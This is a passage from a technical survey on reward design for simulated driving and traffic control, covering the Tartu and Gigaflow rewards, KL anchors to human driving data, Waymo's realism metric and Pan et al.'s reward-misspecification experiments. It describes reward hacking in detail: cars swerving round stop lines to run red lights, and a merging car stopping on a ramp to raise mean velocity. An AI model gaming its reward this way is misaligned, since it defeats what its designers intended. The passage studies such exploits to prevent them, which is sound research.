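| One second of acceleration above 3 m/s² | −0.10 | 0.4 |
| One second at one metre from the lane centre | −0.024 | 0.1 |
| One second of forward driving above 2.5 m/s | +0.0025 | 0.01 |

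A simulation step lasts 0.1 seconds, so each step of harsh acceleration carries a penalty of 0.01. At the strongest braking available, 4 metres per second squared, an emergency stop from 10 metres per second takes 25 steps. The total penalty is 0.25, equal to the reward for one waypoint. The next strongest option, 2.67 metres per second squared, is below the harsh-acceleration limit and carries no penalty. A driver who brakes early loses nothing, while one who brakes late loses the equivalent of one waypoint but avoids a collision penalty equal to eight. For a car at the start of a full route, this puts the indifference point at 50%.

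The collision formula differs from Gigaflow's in a way that matters for reckless drivers. Gigaflow adds the speed part to the weight, so even a driver with a weight of zero loses 1 in a collision at 10 metres per second. In the Tartu version, the weight multiplies everything:

$$r = -C\,(1 + 0.1v)$$

A driver with $C = 0$ loses no reward for a collision at any speed, and it drives on afterwards, because a collision ends the run only for drivers with a weight of at least 0.5. So the Tartu traffic, unlike the Gigaflow traffic, can include drivers with no direct reason to avoid a crash.

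In early experiments, the cars took sharp curves at speeds that real tyres could not hold. The comfort term may have been too weak to prevent this. Reaching the waypoints one second earlier adds about 0.05 to the reward, and a second of hard cornering subtracts 0.05 at the average comfort weight. If the early experiments used similar weights, cornering hard would have increased the total reward for many drivers whenever it saved more time than it lasted. Sisask et al. solved the problem by limiting tyre friction in the simulated physics, so a car that enters a curve too fast now slides wide.

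### Getting round the red light

In CARLA, the two Tartu policies, which differ in network design, scored 30 and 29 on the standard test routes, while Gigaflow scored 93. The one that scored 29, a Transformer, collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow but ran red lights far more often. Sisask et al. watched recordings of 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations.

About 84% of the violations occurred because training and CARLA defined them differently. Training penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if a car has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, so these cars were driving correctly by the rule they had learned.

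The other 16%, or about 18 violations, were reward hacking. A stop line in the simulator covers only the lane that leads into the junction. The cars steered into the oncoming lane, went around the line and drove through the junction on red. They received no penalty because they never touched the line.

The table above shows why this can increase a driver's total reward even at the highest weights. A driver that waits loses about 0.05 per second, as long as it has more waypoints ahead. Driving straight across the line carries a penalty of 1, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more than 20 seconds, but red lights in training last at most ten. Driving in the oncoming lane carries a penalty of 0.25 per second, assuming that the simulator measures the car's angle against that lane. One second there is worthwhile if it saves more than five seconds of waiting and no car is coming.

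The detour carried an even smaller penalty for many drivers in training, because half of them drew their lane-direction weight from a range ten times lower. In that range, the penalty for a second in the oncoming lane is at most 0.025. All drivers share one network, so a habit that was barely penalised in these drivers may have spread to the others.

Sisask et al. propose an additional penalty for driving through a junction while its light is red. This would close the loophole because it directly penalises what the designers want to prevent, for which the stop line was only a proxy.

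Gigaflow's results make the exploit harder to explain. As far as Sisask et al. know, its traffic lights and red-light reward were very similar to the Tartu Transformer's, but its violation rate on the standard routes was 0.01, while the Tartu Transformer's was 2.20. The mismatch in definitions cannot explain the whole gap, because if 16% of the Tartu Transformer's violations on these routes were hacking, those alone would give a rate of about 0.35.

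Several differences between the two systems could matter. Gigaflow trained on distorted versions of CARLA's own maps, while the Tartu cars did not drive through CARLA's junctions until the test. Yellow lights in Gigaflow usually last about two seconds, while each colour in the Tartu simulator lasts from half a second to ten seconds. Gigaflow's policy also had about ten times as many parameters and over a hundred times as much driving experience. Extra training would not normally remove an exploit that increases reward, so the maps or the exact shape of the stop lines seem the likelier causes, but nobody has tested this.

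### Stop signs without a reward for stopping

The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Yield signs are much more common in the city, so Sisask et al. treated the line at every such sign as a yield line and set no penalty for crossing it. Gigaflow may also have had no penalty for crossing stop lines. Its main text mentions penalties for running stop signs, but the term in its appendix applies only to red lights.

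CARLA requires a full stop at stop signs, and the Tartu cars often failed to make one. Of the 117 violations that Sisask et al. watched, 62% happened when the car had nobody to yield to. In another 24%, the car stopped for someone, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous, because the car should have yielded but drove on.

Only the dangerous cases are failures by the designers' standard. At an empty junction, stopping earns nothing and delays the next waypoint, so rolling through is the best policy under the reward and is also what Sisask et al. wanted. The 73 or so cases of this kind count as violations only because the test uses a different rule. In the dangerous cases, the collision penalty should have been enough to make the car yield, unless it had learned to rely on others to brake.

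That second explanation also fits other failures. When a Tartu car pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car, the two sometimes braked and then stood facing each other until the test ended. In self-play, the other car runs the same policy and can help resolve the standoff, but CARLA's cars don't help.

### Which traffic rules emerged

Sisask et al. then built their own scenes on the Tartu map to see which rules the policy had learned from a reward that includes almost no explicit rules.

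It moved to the correct lane before turning in 127 of 128 scenes where it started in the wrong one. It usually changed lanes early and smoothly for right turns, but for left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn, later than a considerate driver would.

The policy did not learn the priority rule at junctions. In 63 scenes, a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would have collided if both had kept their speed. They never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene. The reward explains this well, because one car has to yield to avoid the collision penalty, but the reward is the same whichever car it is. Copies of one policy can therefore settle on any convention, and these copies settled on one that differs from the traffic code.

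The car stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it let them pass in 85% of scenes, mostly by steering behind them without stopping, and drove across in front of them in the other 15%. A walking pedestrian is a collision risk, so the car can avoid the penalty by adjusting its path. The risk is much smaller when the pedestrian is waiting, and the car incurs no penalty for driving past.

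Sisask et al. suggest adding a penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian. They have found no general way to compute whether a car has yielded at a stop line, so they consider learning this from human data.

### What changing each weight did

Random weights are useful only if the policy responds to them. Sisask et al. checked this with events from the last tenth of training.

Drivers with a very low weight on leaving the road hit the border more often, but above a weight of 0.25 the rate was the same for all drivers. It did not drop at 0.5, where hitting the border starts to end the run. Drivers gain little by driving into a road border, so a small penalty is enough to prevent it.

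The collision weight had a different effect, because a collision involves two drivers. Pairs in which both drivers had a weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the drivers had such a low weight, although these drivers appeared in only about a fifth of pairs. A pair with one such driver was therefore at least four times as likely to collide as a pair without one, and the other driver's weight made little difference. A high collision weight gives a driver only limited protection, because a car's crash rate depends heavily on the weights of the cars around it.

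Cars drove at the lane offset they were given, except near the right-hand limit of 0.3 metres, where the road edge probably left too little room.

### Simple and complex rewards in unfamiliar traffic

Both Gigaflow and the Tartu study combine many terms with random weights, so neither shows what the extra terms contribute. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) trained drivers by self-play with two rewards whose weights were fixed. The simple reward gives a bonus of 1 for reaching the goal and has weights of 0.5 on collisions and on leaving the road. The complex one adds nearly all of Gigaflow's other terms, including comfort and lane position, and raises those two weights to 3.

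The drivers were tested in 1,000 difficult scenes from the Waymo recordings. The surrounding cars ran either the driver's own policy or an unfamiliar one, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules that keeps a car in its lane at a safe distance from the car ahead. The table shows the results for the simple reward.

| Surrounding traffic | Collisions caused | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
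| Same policy | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| Model trained on human driving | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Recorded cars that do not react | 21.2% | 63.7% |

The driver caused eight times as many collisions when driving among rule-based cars as among copies of itself. Over 100 billion steps of training, its collision rate among copies stayed close to zero, while its rate among rule-based cars did not steadily improve. The gap was even larger with the complex reward.

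This is good evidence that extra terms alone do not prepare a driver for unfamiliar drivers. The complex reward also has six times the collision weight, and either change could have widened the gap, so the result doesn't show that the extra terms do harm. The simple reward clearly falls short on comfort. Its driver scored between 25 and 29 out of 100 for smooth driving, compared with about 94 for the rule-based driver.

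Distelzweig and colleagues added comfort without retraining. Their combined planner first looks for an acceptable plan from a rule-based driver. If there is none, it simulates the eight most likely actions of the simple-reward policy and picks the best by a score that includes comfort and lane position. Among rule-based cars, this approach reduced at-fault collisions from 4.0% to 0.5% and raised the comfort score from 28 to 46, but it also reduced the share of goals reached from 80% to 67%.

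Some researchers consider reward conditioning a convincing way to handle unfamiliar traffic, but they see two drawbacks. Gigaflow needed an enormous amount of training, and the designer has to choose a range for every weight instead of a single value.

### Aggressive, normal and cautious drivers

To create varied traffic for their tests, Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a policy with random weights and picked three settings from its range.

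| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision weight | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Comfort weight | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Lane-direction weight $\alpha$ | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Its multiplier for speed, $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Highest speed at which the goal counts | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 5 m/s |

Among rule-based cars, the aggressive driver collided most often and reached the most goals. The cautious driver reached the fewest, partly because it had to slow down for the goal to count. It also collided slightly more often than the normal driver, although both had the same collision weight. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that hesitating in dense traffic causes dangerous situations.

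The simple-reward driver caused collisions in 5.9% of scenes with cautious cars, but in only 0.9% of scenes with aggressive ones. It was trained among assertive copies of itself, so aggressive traffic was probably closer to its training conditions.

Some drivers didn't behave as their settings were meant to make them. In one scene, a normal driver failed to complete a left turn, and in another, an aggressive driver used the wrong lane. The reward weights make the wrong-lane driving less surprising. At 10 metres per second, the aggressive driver loses about 0.002 per second by driving against the traffic, compared with 0.09 for the normal driver and 0.275 for the cautious one. The aggressive driver could therefore do so for more than eight minutes before losing as much as it earns at its goal. The aggressive setting was supposed to produce fast, assertive driving, but its weights also put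 almost no penalty on driving on the wrong side.

### Later systems with the same kind of reward

Two systems from 2026 kept the randomised weights but changed what the drivers observe. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) trained drivers on simple rendered camera images instead of exact positions and speeds. It also made the consequences of violations harsher. A car that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light stops where it is for the rest of the episode, so it cannot reach its later goals and becomes an obstacle. *Pictura* placed goals along the lanes, so a car has to drive in the proper lane to reach them.

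In medium traffic, the camera driver's red-light violation rate was 0.058, compared with 0.009 for a driver with the same reward that received the state of each light directly. Yin and colleagues suspect that the camera driver had trouble seeing the lights, which cover only a few pixels. A high violation rate can therefore have causes unrelated to the reward, so the Tartu researchers' inspection of individual recordings was valuable.

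The camera view also removed a form of cheating that no reward term addressed. The driver with direct access to positions sped up at blind corners when no car was hidden there, because it could tell the road was clear. The camera driver approached slowly whether or not a car was hidden.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the randomised reward only to train a teacher, a small policy that receives exact positions. A larger policy then learns from images to reproduce the paths the teacher would take. The larger policy could therefore copy any behaviour the teacher uses to exploit a loophole in the reward, even though it never trains on the reward.

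## Simulated drivers kept close to recorded human driving

The Tartu researchers needed another reward term for every habit they wanted to correct, such as a penalty for entering a junction on red. A different approach uses only a few reward terms and takes the habits from recordings of human driving. The simulated driver earns a bonus for reaching its goal, loses reward for a crash, and receives a penalty for acting unlike an anchor policy, which imitates human drivers.

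### The penalty for leaving the anchor

Designers train the anchor policy by behavioural cloning. They work out what a recorded driver could observe at each moment and what the driver did next, then train a network to give that action a high probability. The clone usually drives badly on its own. People rarely drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and each small error takes the clone into situations the recordings cover less well. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), a clone trained on 30 minutes of driving reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes with recorded traffic.

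The clone then stays fixed while a second policy learns by reinforcement learning. (The discriminators for full-body characters, by contrast, kept changing during training.) At every step, training compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action $a$. The measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \tau(a)\,\ln\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

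Here $\tau$ is the anchor policy and $\pi$ the policy that is learning. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly. Training minimises the sum

$$L = L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the policy earns more reward, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.075. They average the divergence over the situations the new policy gets into, including ones that no recorded driver encountered.

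Suppose a car at a junction can either wait or go, and the anchor waits with a probability of 90%.

| Policy's probability of waiting | KL divergence | Penalty at $\lambda = 0.075$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 3.82 | 0.29 |

If going at once gets the car to its goal half a second sooner, discounting makes a bonus of 1 worth about 0.05 more. The best policy always goes without the anchor, but only 21% of the time with it. If waiting would instead lead to a collision with a penalty of 1, the best policy with the anchor goes 93% of the time. The anchor therefore has most influence when little reward is at stake. It also causes some mistakes, since the policy still waits 7% of the time when waiting means a crash. These figures treat the junction as a single decision and measure $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ in units of reward. Training algorithms often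 rescale rewards, which changes the balance between the reward and the anchor.

### Conventions that the reward leaves open

Self-play can settle on conventions that people do not share. The Tartu cars on the main road, for example, gave way to cars from side roads. This can happen because the reward does not favour the human convention, so a different habit that becomes slightly more common early in training can spread to every car. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, note that cars trained this way may also drive closer together than people would find comfortable, because each car's partners are copies of itself.

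This may be why a small amount of human data can have a large effect. The car learns to steer and avoid collisions from its own practice, so it needs the recordings only to choose between conventions that earn about the same reward.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tested this with almost the same reward as the three-term drivers of 2025. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The policy trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer GPU. The human data came from Waymo's own cars, driven by experts, because their recorded paths are more accurate than those of the cars around them.

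In the main test, the policy controlled one car and all other road users followed their recorded paths. A collision counted as the controlled car's fault if it was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. The comparison model is SMART, a large network that learns by imitation to predict how each road user will move next. SMART trained on the whole Waymo training set, which contains 52 days of data.

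| Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human data | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play, 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play, 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play, 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play, 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation only, 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

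Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the imitation model's rate. But the share of fully successful drives rose only from 96.7% to 96.8%, because more cars left the road. The recordings may explain part of this increase. When researchers replayed the recorded human drives in the simulator, about 1% also crossed a mapped road edge, and a policy that stays close to human driving may copy this.

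The remaining collisions were milder. Without human data, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the level above which the risk of serious injury rises sharply. With the anchor, 2.0% did.

The anchor also slowed the cars, which took an average of 64 steps to finish a drive, compared with 38 without it. Their average distance from the human driver's position at the same moment fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the direction of travel, and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres sideways. In videos, the anchored cars kept longer gaps, cut in less and yielded more at junctions. Their score on Waymo's realism metric rose from 0.680 to 0.725, compared with 0.755 for the imitation model.

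The 30 minutes covers only the driving that the anchor imitates. The maps, starting positions and goals came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours, and each goal is where a real road user ended up. With the same 30-minute anchor but only ten training scenes, the at-fault collision rate was much higher, at 14%.

### Traffic that cannot react

Recorded cars follow their paths whatever the simulated car does. A hurried simulated car reaches a junction earlier than the recorded driver did and may hit a recorded car whose real driver would have slowed down. A patient one may get in the way of a recorded car, which then drives into it from behind.

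The at-fault rule excludes most collisions of the second kind but can count the first, so it probably favours the anchored cars. The collisions it excludes occurred in 0.6% of drives without human data and 2.5% with a 10-minute anchor. This could explain why total collisions rose with ten minutes of data even though at-fault collisions fell.

Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their policies among cars that react, controlled by the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model, in 200 scenes chosen because many paths cross. The table compares policies trained on 50,000 scenes.

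| Human data | At fault, recorded traffic | At fault, reacting traffic | Success, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% | 89.3% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 89.0% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% | 90.8% |

When the other cars could react, 30 minutes of data helped much less, and the success rate did not improve. For policies trained on 10,000 scenes, the at-fault rate in reacting traffic was slightly higher with the 30-minute anchor (3.5%) than without it (3.2%). Rule-based cars are also an imperfect stand-in for human drivers, but the comparison suggests that part of the improvement in the main test comes from matching the timing of traffic that cannot react.

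In another experiment, policies trained directly against recorded cars adapted to that traffic. Their at-fault rate among recorded cars was 0.2% to 0.3%, lower than any in the main table, but it was 0.8% to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves.

### An earlier version and a larger anchor

Cornelisse and Vinitsky had already tried the idea in 2024, also with 30 minutes of driving. Their method, HR-PPO, adds an anchor to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It splits the weight between the two parts of the loss:

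$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$$

At $\lambda = 0.06$, the ratio of the two weights is 0.064, close to the later value of 0.075. The reward was even simpler. A car received 1 for reaching the goal and nothing else, and it disappeared if it crashed or left the road.

In new scenes with recorded traffic, the anchor reduced collisions from 27.3% to 14.7% and raised the share of cars that reached their goals from 67.4% to 76.3%. It also raised the share that left the road from 7.0% to 9.3%, as in the later study. These policies trained in only 200 scenes for about 140 million steps because the simulator was slow. Faster simulation is therefore a major reason that crash rates were much lower in 2026, with or without an anchor.

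The 2024 study also shows that the anchor does not have to drive well. When the researchers replayed the recorded actions, more than 12% of the cars left the road, partly because of errors in the data. The reward corrected most of these mistakes, so the anchored policies left the road in only 2% to 4% of cases on the same training scenes.

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger reference model, a version of SMART trained on about 500,000 scenes. The reference model receives the whole scene, while the policy that learns from it receives only what is within 50 metres of its car. The policy has about 65,000 parameters and the reference model 3.2 million, so the policy can simulate traffic about ten times as fast. Both choose from the same 200 short movements, which makes their probabilities easy to compare.

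Chang and colleagues reverse the divergence and use $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$. In the junction example, a policy that always waits then has a divergence of 0.11, and one that always goes has a divergence of 2.30. Under the other form, both are infinite, because each policy never does something that people sometimes do. The reversed form mainly penalizes actions that people rarely take, and it penalizes a policy less for leaving out some of the actions people take.

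A simpler realism term rewards each action with the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. At the junction, always waiting earns −0.11 on average, while waiting 90% of the time, as people do, earns −0.33. The term therefore favours always taking the most common action over matching the human mix. In the experiments, it made behaviour less varied, and adding it to the ordinary reward gave a realism score of 0.69, compared with 0.73 for the KL penalty. Removing the goal bonus raised the KL penalty's score to 0.74, probably because the bonus had encouraged cars to accelerate unnaturally.

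In the main comparison, ordinary self-play scored 0.710 for realism, HR-PPO 0.716, the new method 0.741 and the reference model 0.766. HR-PPO improved only slightly on self-play, whereas Cornelisse and colleagues later got a clear gain from a small clone. The penalty weight may explain the difference, since Chang and colleagues kept it at 0.01 for HR-PPO because larger values made training unstable.

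Cornelisse and colleagues found that using more than 30 minutes of data did not improve realism, and they suspect the anchor's quality was the limit. Chang and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. Their policy reached 0.73 even with a tiny reference model that scored only 0.64, and better reference models improved it only slightly. The limit may instead be the policy's small size or what it can observe.

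### More terms or more recordings

Cornelisse and colleagues present the anchor as an alternative to rewards like Gigaflow's. They count nine individually tuned terms in Gigaflow's reward and call this kind of work labour-intensive and brittle. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who designed Gigaflow, call its reward minimal.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as tuning. Gigaflow's designers chose a range for most weights instead of a single value, but they still had to choose the terms, and the Tartu cars found a way around a very similar red-light term. An anchor saves some of this work but still requires choosing the recordings and $\lambda$. Cornelisse and colleagues also limited acceleration and sideways movement in the simulator to stop cars from sliding sideways.

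The experiments do not show that an anchor can replace all of Gigaflow's terms. Cornelisse and colleagues did not test Gigaflow's policy in the same scenes. Their own policy does not observe the colour of traffic lights, and the recorded scenes last nine seconds. Gigaflow's random weights also make it possible to produce cautious and aggressive drivers on demand, which a single anchor with a fixed $\lambda$ cannot do.

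### How Waymo measures realism

The realism scores in these studies come from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition for traffic simulators. Each simulator receives about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 continuations, each eight seconds long. The score measures how probable the real continuation was, as estimated from the 32 simulated ones.

For a single feature, such as speed, the calculation for each car has three steps:

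1. Sort the car's simulated speeds, from all 32 continuations and all time steps, into bins. The share in each bin becomes its probability.
2. For every time step of the recording, look up the probability of the bin that contains the real speed.
3. Take the geometric mean of these probabilities.

Suppose there are only two bins, slow and fast, and the real car spends half its time in each. If the simulated cars do the same, the score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$, so even a perfect match can score well below 1. If they drive slowly 90% of the time, the score falls to $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$. The order of events doesn't affect the speed score, because the bins combine all time steps. A car that speeds up when the real one slowed down can still score as well on speed as a car that slowed down with it.

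The final score is a weighted sum over ten features. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the 2025 weights.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.25 |
| Leaving the road | 0.25 |
| Distance to the nearest road user | 0.10 |
| Time to collision | 0.10 |
| Speed, acceleration, and the same two for turning | 0.05 each |
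| Distance to the road edge | 0.05 |
| Running a red light | 0.05 |

Waymo changes the features and weights behind its score every year, so scores from different years are hard to compare. This may be why recent models reach 0.78, while recorded human drivers scored only 0.72 in Gigaflow's comparison.

Half of the metric's weight is on collisions and leaving the road, but it rewards similarity to the recording, not safety. Chang and colleagues found scenes in which sensor errors made two recorded cars appear to collide, so simulated cars that avoided each other scored badly. In another scene, the real car turned into a car park, and a simulated car lost points for driving straight on, although it never left the road. The imitation model in Cornelisse and colleagues' study had the highest realism score but collided more than twice as often as the cars with the 30-minute anchor.

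### Training on the realism score

Since 2025, researchers have also used this metric as the reward. They start with a model that already imitates human drivers and fine-tune it by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for departing from the original model. The self-play drivers, by contrast, began with random movements.

The metric gives a single score to a whole group of simulated continuations, so it doesn't show which of them were good. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) solves this by rescoring the group with each continuation left out in turn. Suppose a group of four scores 0.74 without the first continuation and 0.78 without any one of the others. The four scores average 0.77. The first continuation gets a reward of 0.77 − 0.74 = 0.03, because the group does worse without it, and each of the others gets 0.77 − 0.78 = −0.01.

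Ahmadi and colleagues compared this reward with simpler ones, starting each training run from the same SMART model. The position error in the table is the distance between the recorded paths and the closest simulated continuation.

| Reward for fine-tuning | Realism score | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.7804 | 1.302 m |
| Realism metric | 0.7830 | 1.315 m |
| Small position error | 0.7801 | 1.320 m |
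| No collisions, staying on the road | 0.7786 | 1.346 m |

Training on the metric raised the score by 0.0026, about eight times the standard error. Training on the reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road lowered the score, which gives some support to the view that a few hand-written terms describe human driving poorly.

Training on the realism metric improved the model's score but slightly increased its position error, another measure of similarity to recorded driving. This could be a sign of reward hacking. But the error also rose when the model was rewarded for reducing it, so the fine-tuning itself may be the cause.

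Pei and colleagues use a simpler rule that encourages the model's actions when the realism score is above 0.77, roughly the model's average, and discourages them when it is below. They finish with another round of imitation training so that the model doesn't forget what it learned from the recordings. Their model scored 0.7858 on the public test, compared with 0.7846 for a similar model fine-tuned only by imitation.

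They also cut the weight of the KL penalty from 0.04 to 0.004. If the metric had an easy loophole, the weaker penalty should have let the model find it and score higher, but the score fell from 0.7740 to 0.7732. This gives no sign of an exploit, although the test used only 2% of the validation scenes, and a difference this small could be chance.

Neither team describes an exploit of the metric, but their models had little opportunity to develop one. The KL penalty kept them close to their original versions, and Ahmadi and colleagues went through the training data only once. They call the metric a proxy for realism and suspect that scores are levelling off partly because of its flaws. A model optimised much harder for the metric could raise its score by exploiting those flaws, including by reproducing the sensor errors in the recordings.

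## Proxy rewards in traffic control, and what more capable agents did with them

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether stronger optimisation makes exploits worse. They wrote deliberately faulty rewards, trained increasingly capable agents on them, and measured how well the agents did what the designers wanted. Some of the networks were tiny even for 2022, but researchers still use the same tasks to study reward hacking.

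### Learned cars among simulated drivers

In the traffic task, a few learned cars share the road with simulated human drivers, who follow the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model. The learned cars are meant to improve traffic flow for everyone, so their reward depends on all the vehicles in the scene. The policy chooses each learned car's acceleration based on the positions and speeds of that car and the cars directly in front of and behind it. In one scene, cars from a ramp merge onto a highway. In another, the road narrows from four lanes to two and then to one.

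Pan and colleagues give each task two reward functions. The agent trains on one, the proxy, and they use the other, which they call the true reward, only to evaluate the result. They distinguish three kinds of faulty proxy.

A misweighted proxy has the right terms with the wrong weights. If the city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, which reduces emissions, a proxy that puts too little weight on acceleration allows wasteful driving. An ontological error is measuring the right thing with the wrong quantity, such as mean velocity instead of commute time. A scope error is measuring over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. The red-light penalty that the Tartu cars drove around had a similar fault because it covered only one lane.

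### Why a car stopped on the ramp

The best-known exploit arose at a highway merge, when the reward used mean velocity instead of commute time. Policies with small networks merged and slowed the highway traffic slightly, while those with larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp and never merged.

Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one car on the ramp, driven by a learned policy. If the ramp car merges, all 21 cars drive at 18 metres per second. If it stops, the others drive at 20 metres per second.

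| | Car merges | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Mean velocity | 18.0 m/s | 19.0 m/s |
| Mean time to cover 600 metres | 33 s | 43 s |

The average in the second row counts the stopped car for five minutes, and it keeps rising if the simulation runs longer. A stopped car's velocity is zero however long it stands there, so it can lower the mean velocity by only a twenty-first, its share of the cars. Stopping therefore raises the proxy whenever merging would slow the traffic by more than about 5%. With 100 cars on the highway, the threshold is about 1%.

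Only the velocity term of the reward was flawed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reused the task with a proxy reward that gives velocity a weight of 1, acceleration 1, and headway (the gap to the car in front) 0.1. The true reward is the same except that it uses commute time instead of velocity.

Stopping earned a higher proxy reward than merging, so the policies that stopped were reward hacking rather than stalled in training. The policies that merged were better for commuters only because they were too weak to find the higher-scoring behavior.

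### Nine proxies and four sudden changes

Pan and colleagues built nine proxy rewards in four environments. Besides traffic, the environments were a simulated COVID epidemic in which the agent sets the level of restrictions, the Atari game Riverraid, and a simulated diabetes patient who needs insulin. They varied capability mainly by changing the width and depth of the networks, which changed the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

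| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Lower true reward | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too little weight on acceleration | weights | no | no |
| Traffic | too little weight on lane changes | weights | yes | yes |
| Traffic | velocity instead of commute time | ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | velocity measured only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
| COVID | too little weight on health | weights | no | no |
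| COVID | political cost left out | ontological | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | weights | no | no |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting added | ontological | no | no |
| Diabetes | health risk instead of cost | ontological | yes | no |

In five cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of these, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size and the behaviour changed qualitatively, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the COVID case, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, before many infections were visible. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward also includes the political cost of restricting people who see no reason for it.

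They varied capability in three other ways, each in one environment. In traffic, they rounded the chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More virus testing, which gives the COVID agent better information, had a similar but slight effect. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one.

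### What nine cases can support

The results show that a more capable agent can do worse by the designers' standard, and that the behaviour of smaller agents may not predict this. They don't show how often this happens. The researchers designed the proxies to be faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how many real rewards would fail. Three of the four sudden changes also come from the same traffic simulator.

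The phase transition can be sudden because a car either merges or stays on the ramp, so even a small gain in the ability to optimise can switch it from one to the other. The best speed for Kwiatkowski and colleagues' simplified walker jumped similarly. It is still difficult to predict the network size at which the switch will happen.

Some of the yes-or-no entries are also debatable. In Riverraid, some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the game advanced, which earned them a high reward for surviving without shooting. The table records no harm for that proxy because larger networks generally raised the true reward as well. It also lists the misweighted Riverraid proxy as harmless, although longer training on it lowered the true reward.

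How to judge the diabetes result depends on whose aims count. The larger network reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the viewpoint of a patient with little money and made the expected cost of treatment the true reward. They estimated it from prices of $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, and the safer treatment cost more. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later reversed the roles in the same simulator, making health the true reward and cost part of the proxy.

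Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies without access to the true reward. Their detectors measured how differently an unknown policy and a trusted one acted in the same situations. For the velocity proxy at the merge, the two detectors that averaged these differences gave a harmful policy a higher difference score than an acceptable one only 53% and 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A third detector, which used the range of the differences, reached 71%. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. One author labelled the policies by hand, and the tests included only 10 to 23 policies per task.

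### When no policy can exploit the proxy

A designer would like to know in advance whether a proxy is safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a strict definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

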